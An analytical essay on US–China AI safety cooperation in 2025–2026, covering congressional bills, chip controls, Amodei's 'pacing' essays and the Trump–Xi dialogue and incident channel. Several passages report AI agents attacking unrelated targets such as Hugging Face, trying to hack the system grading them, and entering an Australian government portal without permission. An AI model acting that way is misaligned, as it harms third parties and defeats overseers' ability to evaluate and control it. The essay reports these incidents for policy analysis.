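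The Huawei comparison works for dependence but less well for the difficulty of removal, because a company can replace a downloaded model much faster than a carrier can replace the equipment on thousands of masts. The chairmen also warned that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. If so, that is a reason to develop better tests, which would also be useful for American models.

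The committee's position on research ties could affect safety cooperation more directly. In reports from 2024 and 2025, it counted thousands of papers that researchers with US defence funding had written with Chinese co-authors, many of them at institutions linked to China's military. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, responded with the SAFE Research Act. It would deny federal science funding to researchers who had worked in the previous five years with people affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity". Co-writing a paper with such a person or supervising them as a student could be enough to disqualify a researcher.

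Moolenaar's bill would have affected American safety researchers with Chinese co-authors, even though it was not about alignment, because many of them work at universities that depend on federal grants. A professor would probably drop a Chinese co-author rather than risk a laboratory's funding, even if the paper were harmless. The committee has a fair point that joint work passes on skills that a published paper does not. But Americans also learn skills from their Chinese co-authors, and without joint work they would lose one of their better ways of finding out what Chinese laboratories know. The House included the measure in its defence bill in September 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law.

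At the committee's June 2026 hearing on technology theft, several witnesses described decades of losses to China, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

### Would joint alignment research have been a crime?

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, went further than Moolenaar. On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, he introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have banned trade in AI technology and intellectual property with China in both directions, American investment in Chinese AI development, and AI research in China or with Chinese organisations. Hawley argued that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would eventually be used against the United States.

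Hawley's bill would almost certainly have made joint alignment research illegal. His announcement listed no exception for safety work, and the bill's stated purpose was to stop Americans from "advancing artificial intelligence capabilities" in China. A researcher would struggle to argue that alignment falls outside that phrase, because the standard alignment methods also make a model more useful.

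It is less clear whether this would have been a crime. The bill applied the penalties of existing export law to its trade ban, including up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. For banned research, it appears to have relied on fines of up to $1 million for an individual and $100 million for a company. A researcher in California who wrote a safety paper with a colleague at a university in Beijing would therefore have risked a fine. If she had also emailed him an unpublished technique, a prosecutor might have called the email an export of intellectual property, and she could have gone to prison.

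The bill would have left diplomats free to sign declarations, hold talks and report incidents. But they would have had little technical work to build on, since most alignment experts work for companies and universities.

Hawley takes the dangers of AI seriously. In September 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing, including for loss of control. He wants Americans to deal with the problem without Chinese partners. That position makes sense if Chinese laboratories are unlikely to cause a catastrophe outside China, or if they will solve alignment without help, but Hawley has not shown that either is true. His decoupling bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

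### The chip bills of 2026

Three bills on chips have come much closer to passing. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that members moved in July 2026 to put them into the annual defence bill, and that China's government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains. Members usually attach measures that might fail alone to the defence bill, because Congress passes one every year. By October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

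Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. His was the last approval that the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, who describes the three bills as follows:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it would restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips in foreign data centres.
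- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving partner countries 150 days to align their own rules.

As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the combined bill. The year before, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House backing, to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act.

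All three bills deal with hardware, so they would not stop officials or scientists from meeting, but they would change what the United States could offer. If the president signed the defence bill in December, the Blackwell ban would last until at least mid-2028, and until then American negotiators could hardly trade those chips for a safety commitment. Because the ban has an end date, they could still negotiate over the chips later.

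The Chip Security Act might make limits on AI training easier to verify, because a government has to know where the chips are to enforce a cap. But the tracking would cover only chips that leave the United States. It would give Washington some information about China's computing power without giving Beijing any about America's, so China would have little reason to accept it as the basis for an agreement. Chinese suspicion of the H20 chip showed China's distrust of such features.

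The MATCH Act also matters for verification. The more chips China can make for itself, the fewer an American tracking system will cover. Slowing Chinese production would preserve that coverage for longer, but it would also give China another reason to become independent of the system.

The OVERWATCH Act's rule on foreign data centres is also in tension with the USCC's plan to rent chips to Chinese customers. Both are meant to control remote access, but the commission would have allowed it under supervision, hoping that Americans could keep monitoring Chinese developers.

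The chip bills have support from both parties. Jim Banks, a Republican, leads on OVERWATCH in the Senate, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backs all three bills. The administration has been less keen. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States needed no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips for China, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). A ban on Blackwell chips would be consistent with his statement, but the 30-day review would let Congress overrule the administration on some of the less advanced chips it wants to sell.

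### Law, bills and advice

Members introduce thousands of bills in each Congress and pass few of them, so a bill is often better evidence of its sponsor's views than of American policy.

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Meaning for safety cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on human action in nuclear launches | Law since December 2024 | Supports and slightly extends the Lima declaration |
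| Limits on American investment in Chinese AI | Law since December 2025 | Could block a jointly owned laboratory, but not talks |
| Ban on DeepSeek in Pentagon systems | Law since December 2025 | Little direct effect |
| SAFE Research Act | Passed the House in 2025, left out of the final defence law | Would have discouraged joint papers, including on alignment |
| Hawley's decoupling bill | Introduced in January 2025 | Would have banned joint research |
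| OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH bills | Leaders agreed to add them to the defence bill; not yet law | Would leave talks alone but take the newest chips off the table |
| Manhattan Project-style programme | USCC advice, November 2024 | Would conflict with verified limits |
| Assessments of Chinese open-weight models | USCC advice, November 2026 | Would need no Chinese participation |

The laws in the table restrict money, products and weapons. None of them prohibits American officials from discussing AI safety with China, or American scientists from publishing alignment techniques that Chinese laboratories can read.

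### Members who favour talking

The best-known congressional contact with China in 2025 was a September visit by four House members, the first House delegation to go since 2019. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, led the group, which included Democrats Ro Khanna and Chrissy Houlahan and Republican Michael Baumgartner. Smith called for regular talks between the two countries' armed forces, including on newer technologies such as AI. Like NSCAI, he was concerned that each side might misread what the other was doing. The delegation had no power to negotiate an official dialogue of this kind.

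Other members have worried about loss of control without proposing talks with China. At the June 2025 hearing where Jack Clark of Anthropic testified, Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the select committee's senior Democrat, said that developers should not release very powerful AI, American or Chinese, until they knew it was safe, and that he was preparing a bill to that effect. Jill Tokuda, also a Democrat, asked whether a system that escaped human control could become a threat to every country. An American law could keep an unsafe Chinese model off the American market, but it could not stop a Chinese laboratory from training one. Tokuda's concern therefore suggests a need for some arrangement with China.

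Even the USCC, which had called for the race to AGI, has decided it needs to hear from China directly. Its commissioners visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou in July 2026 and discussed AI, among other subjects, with Chinese officials and think tanks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip* (2026). They want to return every year. But Kuiken said in a USCC statement that they could not get many of the meetings they sought, including with leading technology companies, and called this "itself a data point". Chinese companies may have seen little to gain from meeting a body that recommends restrictions on them.

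After Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to open an AI dialogue, the congressional bodies that deal with China kept focusing on chips and Chinese models. The USCC published its report on the day Trump arrived in Shenzhen to see Xi again, the House chairmen followed two days later, and Scott endorsed the chip bills within another two weeks. None of this blocks the dialogue, just as chip controls did not block Biden's. Congress has not written the dialogue or the incident channel into law, so both depend on the president's continued interest, as Biden's talks did before they lapsed in 2025.

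## The AI executives' appeals to governments in 2026

While Congress left talks with China to the president, the heads of the leading AI companies appealed to governments directly. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis addressed the G7 in June 2026. In September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and 11 days later he and Altman spoke to the UN Security Council.

At the G7 summit in France, the three executives urged governments to cooperate on AI under American leadership. China does not belong to the G7, so they were speaking to the United States and its allies. In all the proposals they published that summer, the United States would act first, and the proposals were mostly about who should write the rules. In September, the executives turned to the pace of AI development.

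### The call to slow down

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his posts and a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone and personally put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 percent.

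Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for "pacing", by which he meant slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons for writing it then. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he said had made progress drastically faster since about the summer.

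His second reason was an incident OpenAI had disclosed in August. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. They also tried to hack the system that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

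Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He thought they made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and he compared studying those models' alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models. If slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, he wrote, alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

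He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, permanent access like that of an employee. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
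3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

The other executives responded within hours. According to the Axios timeline that Mok reproduces, Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman wrote at 12:30 p.m. that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Hassabis said the essay "points towards the right path forward". He added that the details needed working through and that he had proposed a standards body for this reason.

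Altman, Hassabis and Musk did not mention China in their posts. Altman endorsed pacing, Hassabis endorsed a direction, and Musk's three words could apply to the whole essay or only to its main point. Their support is good evidence that the heads of rival American companies wanted to slow down together, but it doesn't show that they agreed with Amodei about what to ask of China or what to deny it.

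The French journal Le Grand Continent presented the essay as a change of doctrine. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei had considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. He had become more willing to slow down, but his reasoning about China had changed less. He had been saying since early 2025 that the United States could use part of its lead for safety, and in September he proposed that it start doing so.

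### What the plan asks of China and what it withholds

Amodei said American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian countries allowed, chiefly their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him as saying that otherwise "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". He expected those projects to take the alignment risks that American companies were avoiding. Even if the projects avoided an accident, he thought China would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

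To protect the lead, Amodei wanted the United States not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also asked for a crackdown on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wanted better security at AI companies and action against unauthorised distillation as well.

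His requests of China were much less specific. In the third step, he asks China to coordinate its pace with that of the democracies and to let somebody check that it does, which would come under verified limits. He doesn't say what the limits would be or who would check them. In an interview with CBS News that week, Amodei described his position on China as hawkish. According to Shultz, Amodei would say only that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. He had made the same exception in January.

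The plan gives exact instructions for withholding things from China but only a general hope of working with it. This is partly because Washington can restrict chips on its own but can't settle the terms of a joint slowdown without hearing from Beijing. Still, Chinese officials would find little in it to accept.

Shultz objected that Amodei implied, without evidence, that people in China were unconcerned about losing control of AI. There is published evidence that DeepSeek's models had weak safeguards against misuse in 2025, but much less is public about how Chinese laboratories guard against loss of control. The contrast with "carefully preventing" such risks in America is also generous to American companies, because Amodei's main example of a dangerous failure was American.

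### Beijing's replies

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the appeal "fearmongering". The commerce ministry said it was "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", in remarks that the state-run Global Times carried on 14 September. Stan points out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. Trump had shown no interest in slowing down, so that part of the post was plainly not White House policy. The requests on chips were closer to existing American policy, so the ministry had some reason to treat them as such.

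The newspaper also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while asking for restrictions that slow China down and widen the American lead.

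Xiang summarizes the plan accurately, but the summary doesn't prove the plan inconsistent, because Biden obtained talks and a nuclear statement from Xi Jinping while restricting China's access to chips. But Biden never asked China to limit its AI development. A joint slowdown that began while the United States was ahead and chip controls were still in force would require China to agree to stay behind.

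*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) concludes that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries. The threat works only if the United States is willing to hold off when China agrees. Amodei would keep the chip controls whether or not China agreed, so in his plan they add to the American lead without giving China a reason to cooperate.

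His choice of words may also have done harm. A freelance policy adviser argues in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that it is unrealistic to expect Beijing to negotiate after reading the essay's descriptions of China, which include "authoritarian" and "grave danger". The adviser cites a study which found that negative portrayals of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. As the adviser concedes, the study was about the public, not leaders. It therefore bears more on whether American voters would support a deal than on whether Xi would sign one.

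In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment attribute China's position partly to fierce opposition to American containment of its economy. They think the position could change, and Singer expects that Beijing may reconsider as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. This guess is reasonable, since the American executives changed their minds after incidents in their own industry.

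### How long is the lead?

Amodei's ceiling makes the plan depend on the size of the American lead. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra estimates that lead at six to nine months, and says it would be about 18 months if Chinese companies could not distil American models. His six-to-nine-month range includes the eight months that US government testers estimated in May and the six that Eric Schmidt gave in October. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot".

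If American companies took the extra year or two that Amodei wants before reaching some critical level of capability, and Chinese companies did not slow down, the American companies would still get there first only if their lead were longer than the delay.

| American lead today | After a one-year delay | After a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | China ahead by 6 months | China ahead by 18 months |
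| 9 months | China ahead by 3 months | China ahead by 15 months |
| 18 months, without distillation | United States ahead by 6 months | China ahead by 6 months |

Given the lead Chhabra describes, even the shorter delay would put China ahead. Amodei's ceiling rules this out, so he would permit a slowdown of six to nine months at most, less than he says the safety work could use. The United States could slow down for the full year if it lengthened its lead or persuaded China to slow down too. This explains why an essay about safety calls for so much action against smuggling and distillation.

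However, the assumption that China would not slow down is doubtful. By Chhabra's figures, distillation is worth 9 to 12 months to Chinese developers. If American companies released stronger models less often, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would have to make more discoveries themselves. If this halved their speed, they would gain six months during a one-year delay, and the United States would end up level with China or up to three months ahead. After a two-year delay, China would still be three to six months ahead. The halving is only an illustration, and it cannot simply be added to the 18-month case, which already assumes that distillation has stopped.

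Other factors could shorten the American lead instead. China's government might treat an American slowdown as its chance to overtake and give its laboratories more money and chips. Chinese companies could also use their own models to speed up their research, as American companies have done. And a lead of months matters more when progress is fast, so a developer that slows down while its rival speeds up could lose its advantage sooner than the table suggests.

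Critics of the essay argued that it would help China. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), published on the British site UnHerd, sided with Trump, who had spent the week posting about the importance of winning. The table supports this objection to a unilateral delay of a year or more. The objection is less fair to Amodei's proposal, which included a ceiling meant to prevent that result. The proposal is still risky because the ceiling depends on the size of the American lead, which nobody can measure precisely. If American companies believed they were nine months ahead and slowed by eight, but their lead was only six, China would overtake them before they learned of the mistake.

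### At the Security Council

France convened the Security Council's session on AI on 23 September, the day before Trump received Xi in Washington. Before the session, the Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities* listed Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as speakers. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report of the session, names the same three. Neither article lists a speaker from DeepSeek or Moonshot, and the reported Chinese statement came from China's ambassador.

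Amodei told the council that AI could be a risk "to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. He asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for preventing misuse and loss of control. The agreement on biological weapons would be a shared declaration. Common standards for testing would probably need an exchange of testing methods, which is more than he had asked of China in his essay. He was addressing all 15 members of the council, and his requests, as reported, don't single out China.

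Altman's requests were easier to act on. He called for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to notify one another of them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). His proposal extended incident notification from governments to companies, and it was the kind of cooperation that Washington and Beijing were about to agree on.

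As far as the two reports show, neither man asked the council for export controls. Amodei had called for them in a public essay 11 days earlier, but a speaker who wanted China's agreement had good reason to leave the subject out, as with Altman's omissions in Beijing in 2023.

The United States refused. Michael Kratsios said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build new global governance, and that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in AI's benefits. Trump had said the day before that the country "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. The executives were asking an international body for rules that their own government, which has a veto there, had already rejected.

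In the remarks that ABC News quotes, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, did not endorse their requests either. He warned against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" and against unnamed powers that sought "digital hegemony". He said countries should be free to choose their technology and should promote open-source models. His complaint about cliques closely fits Amodei's coalition of democracies. Promoting open-source models conflicts with pacing, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, whereas a company that finds a fault in its own service can withdraw it.

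Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, supported the executives and promised to raise the subject at the G20. Britain has no power to make American or Chinese companies slow down.

Amodei and Altman both told the council that they would slow down when safety required it. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models in the week or so since the two men called for pacing. The releases may be consistent with those calls, since Amodei had defined pacing as something short of a halt. But they show why other governments might want more than an assurance, because people outside Anthropic can't tell whether the company delayed a model for safety or finished it on time.

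### What changed by the end of November

On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which describes the third step as American coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In September, his version of this step had referred to authoritarian governments in general, and he had put export controls in a separate list of measures. In a footnote to the sequel, he praises the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China and encouraging further cooperation.

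Most of the sequel is about American law. Amodei proposes requiring risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones, so that AI does not build its successors without people understanding the result. Another principle would let the government slow frontier development more generally.

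Without waiting for a law, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period and delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). It had also begun to work with embedded evaluators.

On China, Amodei mainly used the sequel to ask Congress for help. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he backed the three chip bills then before Congress and argued that the American advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agreed with him on both points.

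### Too little slowdown, or too little agreement?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The pause in pretraining would cause a delay of only two or three days, though he thinks the model he used slightly understates its effect.

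These are middle estimates from a wide range, and the first pair generously assumes that the waiting period begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. They are still useful to compare with the table above. A five-month delay is shorter than a lead of six to nine months, so the proposed law would probably not give China the lead. The delay would also be well under half the shortest one that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

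Lifland thinks even a year or two is far too little. He expects that making superintelligence safe with high confidence would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He complains that Amodei rarely mentions international coordination and seems to believe a domestic slowdown can make the risk very small.

Under his alternative, the United States would first pause AI research and development, a step that Amodei rejects. It would do so as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the CCP seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume but go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

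An American pause would counter the suspicion that talk of safety is a cover for keeping China behind, because the United States would be giving up something first. But it would use up the American lead during the negotiations. Even the Lima statement, which limited nobody's AI development, took more than a year. If talks on a slowdown took as long and then failed, Chinese companies that had not slowed down could have caught up by then, and Lifland's fallback of staying just ahead would no longer be available.

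The two men disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, and neither can prove his estimate of how long it will take. If one or two more years of research would make powerful AI safe, a longer lead could provide almost all of that time, and Amodei is right to concentrate on chips and distillation. If it would take ten years, no plausible export controls would provide enough time, and the agreement he treats as the third step would have to come first.

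### Could anyone check?

Amodei's step with China and Lifland's agreement would both need verification, but the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, has objected that verifying a slowdown is too hard. Singer is a little more hopeful. He calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible, but he wants companies and governments to invest in it. Leicht says the industry has not agreed on what to measure. A standard for pacing could measure a model's abilities, the computing power a company spends on research, or how the company divides its resources between running current models and building new ones.

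Some of these measures would be much harder to check than others. Suppose China accepted a 60-day waiting period and a company in Hangzhou finished a strong model on 1 March. An inspector would have to confirm that nobody there used it to improve another model before the end of April. Counting chips would not help, since the same chips can serve customers or run experiments. The inspector would need to read internal logs and talk to engineers, which is the access Amodei wants embedded evaluators to have.

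Anthropic can invite METR into its offices, but the same arrangement would reassure Washington about China only if foreigners had similar access to a Chinese laboratory. Hassabis's testing body does not solve this problem of trust either.

A complete freeze on training frontier models would be simpler to verify, because any large training run would break it and inspectors would not have to judge whether a run had come too soon. Amodei had called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in the sequel, but a week later he appeared more open to a pause. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development if it was part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and that he warned against the United States delaying alone.

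EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported that Amodei thought a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted that such an agreement would last, so the headline overstates the change in his position. He preferred a mix of measures including national regulation, controls on chip exports and limits on distillation. The United States could adopt its part of all three without China's consent.

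## The Trump–Xi talks on AI in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The steps they discussed were much smaller than the slowdown AI executives were asking governments for at the time. Only the Washington meeting produced matching written commitments, to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents.

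### From Beijing to New York

CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's readout of the Beijing summit explicitly mentioned technology, though the presidents had touched on it. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

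Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the talks would develop best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. Both governments have reason to want this, since a terrorist group with a strong hacking model could attack either country. But many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so China would almost certainly have had to change its policy on them to meet Bessent's aim.

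In July MacCarthy and Schonander advised the two governments to leave open-source policy, export controls and China's access to American models out of the talks. They wanted a modest exchange of technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems, without negotiations. Semafor found that opinion in the United States did not divide neatly by party. Even supporters of the talks were wary of trusting China, and opponents thought a dialogue could backfire.

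The talks began in September. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described them as the first official US–China talks in Trump's second term devoted only to AI. Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York shortly before Xi's state visit and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry then said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. However, the two governments had already met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI.

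Bessent and He also run the trade talks. Unlike the Geneva delegations, they are senior enough to make decisions, but neither is a specialist in AI. Having the same two men handle both subjects would make it easier to exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other, but a dispute over tariffs could also delay work on AI.

### The September texts compared

The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its list of eight results the next day. The American wording below comes from Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the Chinese wording from Xinhua.

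| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" | The same |
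| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The American and Chinese texts contain the same commitments but differ on timing: an October meeting would have fit the American date but not the Chinese one. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments evidently counted the New York meeting as the first.

Yonhap reports that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound "fake". The White House now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name for the dialogue does not show that the two governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense.

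Neither text defines "incident". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and Berkowitz both pointed out that the American text lacks a definition. Bessent's proposal in New York covered only threats to national security, but neither text includes that limit. The negotiators may have wanted a broader channel, or they may have put off deciding where to set the threshold.

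A threshold based on what agents tried to do would cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, but one based on damage would not. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Beijing might want to hear about such a failure in case Chinese agents had the same weakness, but an American official could reasonably think it concerned only Australia.

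China's list also says that the two countries' armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This item does not mention AI, but the memorandum could help if an autonomous weapon malfunctioned, because officers could explain the failure to each other directly.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. This time China published an account of the meeting, while the Americans described the results mostly in spoken remarks.

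| Subject | American account | China's written account |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Trump: the leaders agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed | Not mentioned |
| Human control | Bessent: the leaders agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions | Xi: AI should always remain under human control |
| Safety risks | Bessent, beforehand: the dialogue would guard against shared risks | Xi: the two countries should coordinate against them |

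Trump gave no details of the guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called them "minimum" rather than "joint", but neither term makes clear what they would forbid.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's account of the talks, has one sentence on AI, which it presents as Xi's view. The remarks it attributes to Trump do not mention AI. By contrast, it reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

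Bessent made his claim about military decisions on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of it. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" unless a human is involved.

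These versions would restrict an army quite differently. Suppose a general orders 500 drones to attack an airbase and lets them choose their own targets. The general has kept to the last version, because a human launched the operation. But the drones are making military decisions without a human, which the first version forbids. Whether the attack breaks the second version depends on whether each strike counts as a major action.

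Neither government recorded the military agreement in a written statement, and Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither had explained how it would work. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered much less, but both governments published it in nearly identical words. Bessent could be right despite China's silence, since China's main readout in 2024 also left out points that its spokesperson confirmed within hours. Still, the agreement is known only from an American television interview, so a Chinese commander could not be expected to follow it.

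Trump and Xi did issue a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. It said that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists its other subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts. The declaration did not repeat that humans must control nuclear weapons, though it was an obvious place to do so and to bring Russia into that commitment. Jake Sullivan has said that Russia opposed such language in the past, which may be why it is missing.

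### Are the dialogue and the channel working?

The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, so the promised November exchange took place at least in that sense. Yonhap had expected the date in the White House text to refer to that meeting, and Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. It is less clear whether officials held a working session. Neither China's account nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions one. They also don't mention any exchange of testing methods, which Bessent had said on 10 November he expected.

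There is also no public evidence that the incident channel is operating. In the same November speech, reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. At the end of the month, Dario Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline, but he may have meant only the agreement to create one.

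Berkowitz notes that some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 agreement that set up the Moscow–Washington hotline specified the circuits and the equipment at each end, but the September texts do not name the offices that would send and receive a warning. They also do not address Carla Freeman's concern about how slowly Chinese officials respond.

The written commitments reach only two of the six kinds of cooperation.

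| Kind of cooperation | In both September texts? | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Shared declaration | No | Spoken claims about guardrails and military decisions; no agreed wording |
| Official dialogue | Yes | Talks in New York; presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen |
| Incident notification | Yes, as a channel to be set up | No published threshold or procedure |
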